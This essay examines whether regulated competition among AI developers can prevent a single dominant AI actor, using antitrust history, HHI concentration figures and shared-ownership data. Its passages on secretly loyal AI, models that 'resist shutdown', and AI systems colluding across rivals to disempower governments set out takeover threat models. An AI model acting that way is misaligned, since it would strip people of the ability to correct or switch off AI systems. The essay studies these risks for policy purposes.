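# Market concentration, shared ownership and regulated competition as a safeguard against a single dominant AI actor

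## What is a dominant AI actor, and what is regulated competition?

Regulated competition is one proposal for keeping any single company, government or AI system from gaining unchecked power through artificial intelligence. Under it, several capable AI developers stay in business and compete for the same customers and staff, while a public authority enforces the rules of competition. American politicians argued over the same idea in the 1912 presidential election, when the worry was dominant companies in oil, steel and tobacco. Regulated competition works only if the competitors are independent of one another.

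Frontier developers, the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, are competing hard in 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi judged that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, struggled in the third quarter of 2026 against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Thezvi also interpreted Anthropic's stock-market filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI.

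Yet much of the money behind the two companies comes from the same sources. At least 95 investors have backed both, according to a tally in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*, although venture capital firms used to regard funding direct competitors as a conflict of interest. Suppliers own shares too. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, all chip or cloud companies, bought shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) adds that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Google therefore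 stands to gain whether a customer picks Claude or Google's own Gemini.

### Companies, governments and AI systems

A dominant AI actor is a company, government or AI system whose lead in AI is so large that no rival, customer or public body can check it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by the policy researchers Stead and Hobbs, uses a similar idea. It defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Concentration is extreme when AI gives one actor or a small group that power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The entrenchment requirement excludes a company that leads for eighteen months and then loses its lead, however rich it became.

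A company could become dominant in several ways. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that a small number of people already run the few organisations at the frontier. Rising development costs could leave even fewer organisations there. Once AI is better than human experts at AI research, the leading project could also improve its methods much faster than its rivals. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* adds the possibility of secret loyalties, where customers throughout the economy and the army install AI systems that appear to serve everyone but in fact serve one person or small group. Present conditions are far from such dominance. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP.

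A government could also become dominant by pulling AI development into a single state project, or by seizing a private developer's systems by law or by force, and it already has police and an army. Heads of state have usually been restrained by their need for other people to carry out their orders. Stead and Hobbs argue that loyal AI systems could weaken that dependence, both for heads of state and for company leaders, who have so far needed their boards and senior executives.

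The remaining possibility is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people who built it. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that such systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes another, that models could "resist shutdown". Companies going public disclose even remote risks, so the passages are weak evidence about likelihood. They do show that the check at stake is people's continued ability to correct an AI system or switch it off. That is the only check on such a system, whereas a company answers to customers, competitors and regulators, and a government to voters, courts and other states.

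### Dominating a market and escaping every check

Antitrust law, which protects competition, centers on the narrower concept of market power, the ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude others without losing so much business that doing so is unprofitable. A company can have a great deal of market power and still answer to the state. Standard Oil dominated American oil refining, but in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break it up.

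The reverse can also happen. Forethought describes company executives or officials who demand exclusive access to the strongest AI systems, citing security or productivity. A developer that kept its best model for its own use would have no sales of that model, so an authority's measurements of market share would not include it.

Still, the two kinds of power reinforce each other. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the AI supply chain, the economist Akimitsu (2026) relays Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a firm both the money to acquire political influence and a reason to want it, and that this influence then protects the market power. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) apply similar reasoning to an AI oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They expect it to bring higher prices,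 worse service, national dependence on single suppliers, wealth concentrated among a few executives and shareholders, and outsized corporate influence over politics and public information. People who worry about unchecked power therefore have a good reason to care about antitrust. But the argument describes a tendency, and most companies with large market shares have never come close to escaping the state's control.

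### Regulated competition and its alternatives

Regulated competition is rivalry under enforced rules that stop participants from colluding, shutting others out or buying influence over the regulator. In an unregulated market, by contrast, a winning firm may use its gains to prevent further competition. In a licensed monopoly, the state accepts a single supplier and controls its prices and terms, as many governments do with local electricity networks.

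In *Public Policy In Respect To Monopoly Part 5*, the economist Frank Fetter matched these options to the candidates in the 1912 US presidential election. President Taft's Republicans wanted to prosecute monopolies under existing law. Theodore Roosevelt's Progressives wanted, for the most part, to keep the trusts (large industrial combinations) and regulate them. Woodrow Wilson's Democrats wanted to maintain competition and regulate it.

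Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, was the best-known advocate on Wilson's side. In *The Solution of the Trust Problem*, an article for *Harper's Weekly*, he argued that the law should prevent private monopolies from forming, because no regulator had ever removed, or could remove, the menace they posed. In his view, competition ends when competitors agree to combine or use methods meant to crush a rival, never because of greater efficiency. Experience had shown what those methods were, and his list includes selling at cut-throat prices, spying, running "fake independents" under false names, penalising customers who also bought elsewhere, and cutting competitors off from essential raw materials. Congress could therefore specify the methods in law and ban them, and a federal commission could help enforce the bans.

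Cutting rivals off from materials is now called foreclosure, which means using control of an input or sales channel to deny rivals access or worsen their terms. A recent case outside AI shows how it can be regulated. Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) agreed to let the advertising group Publicis buy LiveRamp, a data-connection service that competing agencies rely on. The FTC's proposed order would require Publicis, for five years, to offer rivals neutral access on fair terms, wall itself off from their data, and admit an independent auditor. The order would protect rivals' ability to keep competing and leave prices to the companies.

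Brandeis's claim about efficiency is the weak point of his argument when it is applied to AI. Narechania has argued that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly, a business in which one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. If that is right, a frontier developer might end up alone without doing anything on Brandeis's list, and keeping rivals in business would make the market more expensive to serve. Narechania and Sitaraman favour rules set in advance, such as duties to serve all customers on equal terms, along with publicly provided alternatives, rather than simply accepting a monopoly. Brandeis himself wrote that if a monopoly ever proved desirable, the public should own it. The Benton Institute's *Brandeis, Competition, and Sectorial Regulation* notes that he also accepted government price-setting in exceptional industries, but insisted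 that regulation should work to preserve and create competition.

For anyone whose main fear is unchecked power, the key difference between a licensed monopoly and regulated competition is how much each depends on the regulator. A licensed monopoly depends on it entirely, and the regulator has to oversee one very large company that knows far more about the technology than it does. Under regulated competition, rivals provide some of the restraint and some of the information. They can also lobby together, so the definition of regulated competition has to include a regulator.

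### Measuring concentration

Authorities usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of every firm's squared percentage share of the market.

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the squares of those shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, which add up to an HHI of 3,000. A monopoly has an HHI of 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many small firms has an HHI close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The firm with 40 percent is four times the size of the one with 10 percent, but adds sixteen times as much to the total. The HHI is lower when shares are more even. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, for which the HHI is 2,600.

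Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, an interpretation Akimitsu credits to the economist Morris Adelman. The four firms with an HHI of 3,000 are as concentrated as 3.3 equal-sized firms.

In the United States, a market is "highly concentrated" if its HHI is above 1,800, so a market of five equal firms qualifies, at 2,000, but one of six doesn't, at 1,667. A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* replaces *a*² + *b*² with (*a* + *b*)², which raises the HHI by 2*ab*. If the firms with 20 and 10 percent merged, it would rise by 400, to 3,400. *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines that the U.S. Department of Justice shares with the FTC, sets out when the agencies presume that a merger is illegal. The merger must raise the HHI by more than 100 and either leave it above 1,800 or give the merged firm more than 30 percent of the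 market. Companies can try to rebut the presumption.

The threshold dates from 1982. The agencies loosened it in 2010 and restored it in 2023. WilmerHale's *Here to Stay?* (2025) reported that the Trump administration's antitrust officials kept the 2023 guidelines in force.

A high HHI does not prove market power. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's caution that a firm may have won more customers by being efficient, and that an industry-wide figure may not match any market in which buyers actually choose. A more important limitation for AI is that the formula treats every firm as independent. If a single fund bought a fifth of each of the four firms in the example, the HHI would still be 3,000. A modified version, the MHHI, adds a term for shared ownership.

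### The main American rules

| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Prohibits agreements between separate firms that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price-fixing. |
| Sherman Act, Section 2 | Prohibits winning or keeping a monopoly by shutting rivals out, and attempting to. Growing large by selling a better product is legal. |
| Clayton Act, Section 7 | Prohibits buying shares or assets where the effect may be to lessen competition substantially or to tend to create a monopoly. The "solely-for-investment" exemption protects buyers who hold shares only as an investment and do not use them to lessen competition. |
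| Clayton Act, Section 8 | Restricts interlocking directorates, in which the same person or firm has representation on the boards of competing companies. |
| Merger control | Provides for official review of deals that give one firm control of another or, in some countries, material influence over it. |

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires the parties to certain acquisitions to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before closing (Lindsay, Stilson and colleagues, *Increase in HSR Reportability Thresholds and Filing Fees and Other HSR Developments*, 2026). Reporting starts at deals worth $133.9 million in 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds & Fees Announced* (2026).

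### Shared owners

Common ownership, which lawyers also call horizontal shareholding, means that one investor holds shares in several competing firms. For example, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital has money in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI wins a contract from Anthropic by cutting its price. An investor in OpenAI alone is better off, but an investor with equal stakes in both gains from one and loses from the other, and the two companies' combined revenue falls by the amount of the price cut.

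Cross-ownership means that a firm holds shares in a competitor. For example, the gunmaker Beretta recently agreed to buy stock in its rival Sturm, Ruger. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that the FTC ended its investigation with an order barring Beretta from placing non-independent directors on Ruger's board. Alphabet's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic are also cross-ownership.

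The AI stakes have their own limits. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon can hold at most 12% of Anthropic, with no votes, board seat or board observer. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its share sale, states that the holders of its non-voting stock are primarily strategic business partners, and that a share belonging to the founders' company carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. So these partners cannot vote the management out. But NDTV Profit also reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through its relationships with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a company may listen to such partners even if they have no vote.

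None of these investments merges two AI developers or changes the HHI. They still raise the questions of when a nominally open market stops being open in practice, and whether antitrust authorities should look at the owners of competing companies as well as the companies themselves.

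## Why would competing developers keep one from dominating, and when would they fail?

The argument for relying on competitors starts from history. David Brin, a science fiction novelist who trained as a physicist, holds that powerful people have behaved tolerably only when rivals could expose and punish their misdeeds. He calls this reciprocal accountability and wants to extend it to AI. A group of economists and lawyers in Germany reached a similar view of private companies in the 1930s, after cartels had spread through much of the country's industry.

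### Brin's argument

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), Brin argues that for thousands of years strong people used new technologies to prey on weak ones. Codes of ethics did little to stop them, he writes, because clever people argued their way around the rules. The one method that worked, though never perfectly, was to flatten hierarchies and make members of the elite compete under rules, so that a lawyer faced another lawyer and a corporation faced another corporation.

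*Disputation Arenas* (Brin, 2000), an older law-journal article, explains the mechanism better. It describes science, democracy, courts and markets as "accountability arenas" that work in two stages. Competitors first prepare in private, in a laboratory, a party headquarters, a lawyer's office or a company. Then an event they can't avoid brings them face to face, such as a scientific conference, an election, a trial or a shop where customers compare products. Private preparation alone would produce isolated camps that distrust each other and eventually go to war. People have adjusted the rules over many years to make cheating harder, so even selfish competitors often serve the public by pointing out each other's mistakes.

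Brin thinks most people picture the future of AI in one of three ways, each resembling an old political failure. A few institutions might own all the strong AI systems, as feudal lords owned castles. AI systems might copy themselves everywhere without limit, which would be chaos. Or they might merge into a single ruler, which would be despotism. He sees no way to hold AI to account in any of them. People will soon be too slow to catch an AI system that lies or cheats, so he would give the job to other AI systems, which could keep pace as they all improved. The roboticist Hans Moravec had a similar idea earlier, according to the Foresight Institute's *mind children*.

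For this to work, each AI system has to be a distinct individual, because nobody can punish a system that splits into many copies. Brin proposes that every highly capable system keep a "Soul Kernel", an identifying record stored in one specific piece of hardware. Customers and other AI systems could check this record and refuse to deal with any system that failed the check. Systems that reported another's misconduct would earn rewards such as memory or processing power. AI systems would also have to be "of relatively equal competitive strength".

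Brin's *AIlien Minds* (2026) develops the proposal. When a reader asked ChatGPT to review the book, the chatbot summarised the idea as many AI systems watching each other. Brin complained, in *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'* (2026), that this left out the difficult part, which is how to give very intelligent systems a reason to police each other "even after the corporations and governments lose control". His answer is to copy nature, with separate individuals and selective reproduction.

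He doesn't expect a pause in AI development to provide the safeguard instead. In *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from the book published by Metro Silicon Valley, he grants that biologists paused genetic engineering for about six months in 1975 while they agreed on safety procedures. But the laboratories then were few, known to each other and open about their work, and he thinks none of that is true of AI.

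Brin's scheme also needs rules and someone to enforce them. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2026) writes that competition without rules "quickly dissolves and fails", and that political processes exist to make those rules. The rules are needed to prevent cheating. A company that is ahead can sometimes gain more by blocking its rivals than by improving its product, and if it gets away with that, honest competitors lose. In an earlier blog post, Brin wrote that regulation can also go too far, when officials try to dictate outcomes in detail.

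The historical evidence for competition is weaker than Brin suggests when he writes that nothing else has ever worked. Courts and elections depend on a state that has far more force than any litigant or candidate and can enforce the result. Countries compete without such an authority above them, and their rivalry has produced world wars as well as restraint. The historical record therefore supports competition under an authority stronger than the competitors, but it is uncertain whether any human authority could stay stronger than very capable AI.

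Brin's proposal also differs from ordinary competition between AI companies. Today a few developers each own AI systems that they train to obey, which is close to the feudal arrangement he rejects. These companies can restrain each other by winning customers, hiring away staff and publicising each other's failures, but their AI systems would not necessarily restrain each other.

### The German ordoliberals

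Walter Eucken, an economist, and Franz Böhm, a lawyer, founded the Freiburg School in the early 1930s. Their movement, ordoliberalism, favoured free markets within a legal order that prevented anyone from accumulating too much power. Böhm called competition the "greatest and most brilliant instrument of disempowerment in history" (translation by the Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse).

Germany had tried the opposite, letting companies form cartels, which are agreements to limit competition among themselves. Many economists blamed excessive competition for the bankruptcies during the depression of 1873 to 1894, and they welcomed cartels. In 1897 the Imperial Court ruled that cartel contracts were binding, so a member couldn't leave if the others objected. According to a history of the ordoliberals in ProMarket, Germany had about 700 cartels in 1914 and about 2,500 in 1930, and they controlled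 markets and lobbied the government. A 1923 decree addressed abuses but didn't ban cartels. When the Nazis came to power, they passed a Compulsory Cartel Act and took over the cartel system.

Eucken, in *The Competitive Order and Its Implementation* (1949), explained how an unregulated market gets into this condition. Three bakers in a medieval town have little reason to compete if they can agree to share a monopoly, and sellers everywhere feel the same temptation. Those who succeed become pressure groups and obtain laws that protect their position, which makes them still more powerful. Eucken concluded that businesses should be free to decide what to make, buy and sell, but not to choose the rules.

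Eucken proposed a monopoly office, independent of the economics ministry and subject only to the law. It would break up avoidable monopolies and supervise unavoidable ones, such as a city's gas supplier. It would also ban rebates for loyal customers and methods much like those on Brandeis's list. Eucken compared proper competition to a race in which each runner tries to go faster and nobody trips anyone else.

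AI does not fit this scheme well. Eucken's ideal was a market like the one for wheat, where no farmer sells enough to affect the price. He thought a market with a few large sellers was unstable and likely to end in a cartel or a single winner, although he believed a strict monopoly office could keep it stable. In his example, the office dissolves a cartel of seven cement makers. None of the seven would then try to crush the others, he argued, because the usual methods would be illegal and a company that won fairly would come under the office's close supervision. Regulated competition would have to produce much the same result among frontier developers. Eucken's example is hypothetical, however, so it illustrates how the system should work but is not evidence that it does.

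After the Second World War the Allies broke up the German chemical giant I.G. Farben. Böhm had called for "pitiless de-concentration" of private business, and he helped write West Germany's 1957 competition act as a scholar and member of parliament. Cole and Hartmann, in *Ordoliberalism*, used the drafting committee's records to show how far his position had softened by then. The committee agreed that the law should leave dominant positions alone and act only against their abuse. Böhm said that a law couldn't forbid a company from growing to its most efficient size. He worried less that dominant companies would overcharge customers than that they would keep new competitors out.

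Böhm was still afraid of political pressure. He told the committee that before the war the economics minister had used his power to intervene in cartel cases only twice, both times under pressure. Böhm therefore wanted parliament to write any exceptions into law, so that no official could grant them. The rest of the committee voted him down, and industry lobbyists won exemptions in the final act.

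Scholars disagree about how much ordoliberalism influenced European competition law. David Gerber considered it a dominant influence. Pinar Akman thinks this is an exaggeration, partly because European law doesn't prohibit dominance in itself. Cole and Hartmann reply that by the mid-1950s the ordoliberals didn't want to prohibit dominance either.

Böhm's change of mind matters for AI because punishing abuse after the fact only works if the authority is still stronger than the company when the abuse comes to light. Avenir Suisse concludes from his work that regulators should be patient with technology companies, since Nokia, BlackBerry, Yahoo and Skype all eventually lost strong positions. That is reasonable advice for regulating a phone maker, but bad advice when a company's lead could become permanent.

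### Five conditions

These arguments imply that competitors can keep a leader in check only if five conditions hold. There must be several rivals of similar strength, and they must be independent of one another. No rival can be able to buy favorable rules. Customers and staff must be able to switch developers, and developers that fall behind must be able to catch up.

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of rivals matters. Suppose that each rival has a 30 percent chance of noticing that the leader is cheating. A single rival will miss it 70 percent of the time. If four rivals look independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, so the chance that at least one notices is 76 percent. For *n* rivals who each have a chance *p* of noticing, the formula is:

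Chance that someone notices = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The rivals also need enough strength to act on what they find. Eucken didn't think a cement syndicate faced real competition when its only rivals were small outsiders "living in its shadow".

The 76 percent figure assumes that each rival's chance of noticing is independent of the others'. If all four use the same monitoring software, or train their AI systems on the same data, they will tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, either all four notice or none does, and the chance that at least one notices falls to 30 percent.

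Rivals also need independent interests. Suppose a developer finds a serious fault in the leader's product, and publishing it would cost the leader $100 million in profit and earn the developer $60 million. The developer should publish, but an investor who owns 10 percent of each company would lose $4 million overall and prefer silence. Eucken described a similar problem in German coal mining. A 1919 law put workers' representatives into the management of the coal syndicate to protect the public interest, but mine workers often agreed to higher coal prices in return for higher wages.

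It is hard to protect regulation from corporate influence while also keeping it up to date with AI. Böhm would put all the rules in legislation, which leaves officials with few favours to hand out. But legislation is slow, and Brin complains in his WIRED essay that human institutions already move far more slowly than AI. A regulator with wide discretion can react faster, but companies then have more reason to lobby it. Eucken's independent office is a compromise in which officials make the decisions and the law protects them from ministers and companies. Its independence depends on continued political support for that law.

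A scandal does little harm to the leading developer if its customers can't leave. To leave, they need a comparable product and a way to take their data and software with them, which is why exclusive contracts do damage even when prices are low. Employees who can take their skills to a competitor are also a check, since a company that behaves badly may lose people it depends on. That check will weaken if AI systems take over most of the work, because the company will no longer need the people who might resign.

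If laggards can't catch up, each round of competition leaves fewer rivals for the next. Eucken worried about patents for this reason. He suggested making patent owners license their inventions to every serious applicant for a reasonable fee, which the patent office would set if the parties couldn't agree. In AI, the equivalent might be giving rivals access to chips, data or research methods. But if rivals could copy every advance immediately, developers would have much less reason to pay for research, so the rules have to let leaders profit from their advances while still giving rivals a way to catch up.

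### Collusion between AI systems

Even if the companies are independent, their AI systems might work together against people. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes a future in which the American and Chinese armed forces each depend on AI for protection from the other's AI. Developers will probably train these systems in broadly similar ways, and the training could give them reasons to undermine human control. The systems might then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes such a deal. This would be much more serious than pricing software learning to keep prices high, because people could lose the ability to correct or switch off the systems.

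The engineer Eric Drexler replied to this worry in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that collusion among AI systems is fragile and that people can make it more so. A conspiracy is hard to sustain among many systems with different abilities, knowledge and tasks. It is especially hard if they can't communicate freely or remember earlier dealings with each other, and if they are rewarded for finding faults in each other's work. For example, one system could write a program while several others, from different developers, competed to find flaws in it. Any system that hid a flaw would be relying on all the others to hide it too.

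Drexler's precautions suit an organisation that controls every system involved and decides what each can see. They would be much harder to apply across an economy in which AI agents from different companies exchange messages and remember one another. Brin expects that AI could easily divide itself into separate units, but admits that keeping them separate enough to compete sincerely may be a problem.

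The risk of collusion is still a poor reason to prefer a single developer, because that developer's systems might all share the same hidden fault. But independent companies aren't enough. If several developers use the same training methods, or train their models on each other's outputs, their systems may be too alike to check one another.

### A lead that keeps growing

The top developers have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, according to Planned Obsolescence. A lead of that size is small at an ordinary pace of progress, but it could become very large if AI takes over AI research.

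Suppose the amount of useful work a developer's AI can do doubles every six months. A three-month lead is then worth half a doubling, so the leader's AI can do about 1.4 times as much as its rival's. Now suppose the leader automates its research and progress becomes ten times faster, with a doubling every 18 days. If the rival reaches the same point three months later, the lead is still three months, but the leader has had five more doublings and its AI can do 32 times as much as the rival's.

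This could happen soon. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is a narrow basis for such a precise date. But the safeguard would still have to work if such AI arrived a few years later.

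If one company had a large enough lead in AI, its leaders could seize power. If no other AI were good enough for defence, the police and armed forces would have to buy from that company, and Planned Obsolescence says we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If that AI were secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, it would give the chief executive agents throughout the government. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons.

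How likely one developer is to dominate depends on what limits the speed of research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes between AI that improves only software, AI that also improves chip designs, and AI that also expands chip production. One company could improve its software very quickly with the chips it already has. Designing and making better chips involves many companies in several countries, so the leader would still depend on others and its rivals would have more time to respond. Nobody knows how far software can improve before a shortage of chips slows progress.

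Regulators could try to keep several companies at the same level. Planned Obsolescence doubts they could do this precisely, and warns that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. The post favours other measures, which would need a third party to verify that companies comply.

No reply to this objection is fully convincing if automated research turns out to be very fast. The rivals would no longer be similarly strong, those behind couldn't catch up, and customers would have no comparable alternative. Sales figures leave out unreleased systems, so an authority would need another way to learn what those systems can do. It would also need the power to act before a company had abused its position. In that respect, Eucken's plan to prevent power from forming suits AI better than the German act of 1957, under which authorities acted only after abuse.

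### Seizure by a government

Antitrust law governs companies, so it can't stop a government from nationalising the leading developers by statute, and a ruler prepared to take them by force is unlikely to be deterred by a competition authority. Companies can also compete under an unaccountable government. Brin gives the example of China, which he describes as having a small group at the top of the Communist Party that oversees more competitive systems below.

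Eucken thought that using public ownership to solve the problem of private power made matters worse, because nationalisation merges economic and political power and gives the supervisors an interest in the monopoly they supervise. He pointed to Germany's state railway, which the government protected by restricting competition from motor vehicles.

Competition can still make a takeover harder. German industry had already organised itself into cartels, which gave the Nazis a ready-made system to control. A ruler who wanted to seize several independent AI developers would instead have to deal with separate managers, staffs and security systems, and any company that held out could warn the public. That protection is limited if all the companies are in one country, within reach of the same police.

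Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests a more direct use for competitors. It recommends that governments buy military AI systems from multiple suppliers and that no single person control more than a small fraction of those systems. A competitive market can provide the suppliers, but courts, legislatures and the armed forces would have to enforce the limit on any one person's control.

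## How concentrated is the AI industry?

The AI industry is a chain of markets. A company that sells AI answers needs a model, a cloud data centre to run it, chips for the data centre, and specialised machines and materials to make the chips. Akimitsu measured concentration in many of these markets with the HHI, using the latest figures available in July 2026. American authorities call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. Concentration is lowest in the market for models, which get most of the public attention, and much higher among suppliers of chip components and equipment.

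| Layer | Basis of the figure | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Usage on the OpenRouter platform, 20 July 2026 | 19% (top provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Revenue, 2025 | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Market estimates, 2025 | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | Market estimates, 2025 | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
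| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | Market estimates, 2025 | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography, which prints the circuits | Number of makers | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

### How the figures are built

OpenRouter is a marketplace that software developers use to send requests to hundreds of models. Akimitsu calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 1,150 from the named providers' shares there. The true figure is slightly higher because the calculation omits small providers. Counting the frontier models that each developer produced in 2025 gives a lower HHI of about 490, but this method gives an obscure model as much weight as a popular one.

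Usage on OpenRouter is a poor guide to who earns the money. It leaves out people who use the ChatGPT app and companies that buy directly from a developer, and cheap models can process a great deal of text for little revenue. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, handled nearly a third of the text on OpenRouter by late 2025, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Yet closed providers, which keep their parameters private, took 96 percent of the model revenue on the platform between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Chinese open-weight models reached about 66 percent of usage on OpenRouter in July 2026, so revenue may have shifted too.

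An HHI based on revenue would probably be much higher than 1,150. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., August 2026) refers to an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" and puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. If, hypothetically, each company had 40 percent of the industry's revenue, their shares alone would produce an HHI of 3,200. A survey by the software nonprofit Mozilla found that 73 percent of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57 percent had adopted open models, but these percentages aren't market shares because many companies use both.

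The cloud figure does use revenue, but it covers ordinary business computing as well as AI. The figures for chip components are easier to interpret. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory, and shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent would give exactly 4,174. The packaging figure is the square of TSMC's 90 percent share. Only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so that market has the maximum score.

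Akimitsu estimates that Nvidia supplied about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run models, in 2025. Akimitsu gives no HHI for this market, but Nvidia's share alone would contribute about 7,400 points. That share may have changed during 2026, because the supply of Google's own chips is growing quickly. Broadcom, which produces them, shipped twice as much computing power in its third fiscal quarter as in its second, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

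None of these numbers takes account of shared ownership.

### Where to draw the market

An HHI can mislead if the market is defined too broadly. Akimitsu's hardware markets are reasonably narrow, because a chipmaker that needs an extreme-ultraviolet machine has nothing else to buy. The model market is much broader, combining the strongest models with cheap ones that do routine work. A customer with a difficult task may not regard those as substitutes. If only three developers had models that could do the task, and their sales were equal, the HHI for that narrower market would be 3,333.

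The narrower market is more relevant to unchecked power, because a cheap model that sorts email gives a government or a rival company little help against a frontier developer's best system.

Measured concentration also changes when developers are grouped by country. Akimitsu calculates that the HHI for the nationality of frontier developers rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released up to July. The United States and China account for nearly all of the concentration. If either government seized the developers on its territory, it would therefore have only one serious foreign rival.

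Akimitsu concludes that antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated layers, because foreign companies or states control them. This is too sweeping for AI chips, since Nvidia is American, but a court cannot create a second maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines.

Control over these inputs matters more for power than for prices. If a metal accounts for 0.1 percent of the cost of a chip, doubling the metal's price raises the chip's cost by only 0.1 percent, but a chipmaker that can't get the metal can't make the chip. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. Competition among model developers is no protection if they all need the same supplier.

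### The gap between the leaders

The leading developers' models are very close in ability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-point gap is about two and a half months of progress.

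On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Its five-point lead over the previous record equalled about four months of progress, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only eight days later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two models as sharing the top of the index.

Other rankings put them in a different order. Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on work in fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite being weak at software engineering. Similarly, its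 predecessor set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at programming, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

These comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, but developers restrict access to some of their models. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved customers. Organisations must apply for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards.

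### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models provide a different kind of check, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each one trails by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true lags may be longer, since closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

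The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on security tests comparing the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute, using its own tests, estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

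Anyone can download the best open-weight models, but most people who want to use them have to rent computing power. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3, an earlier version, takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and that Mozilla recommends at least 64 accelerators to serve it. Models small enough for a single server are considerably weaker. The companies that rent out computing power depend on the same few chip suppliers as everyone else.

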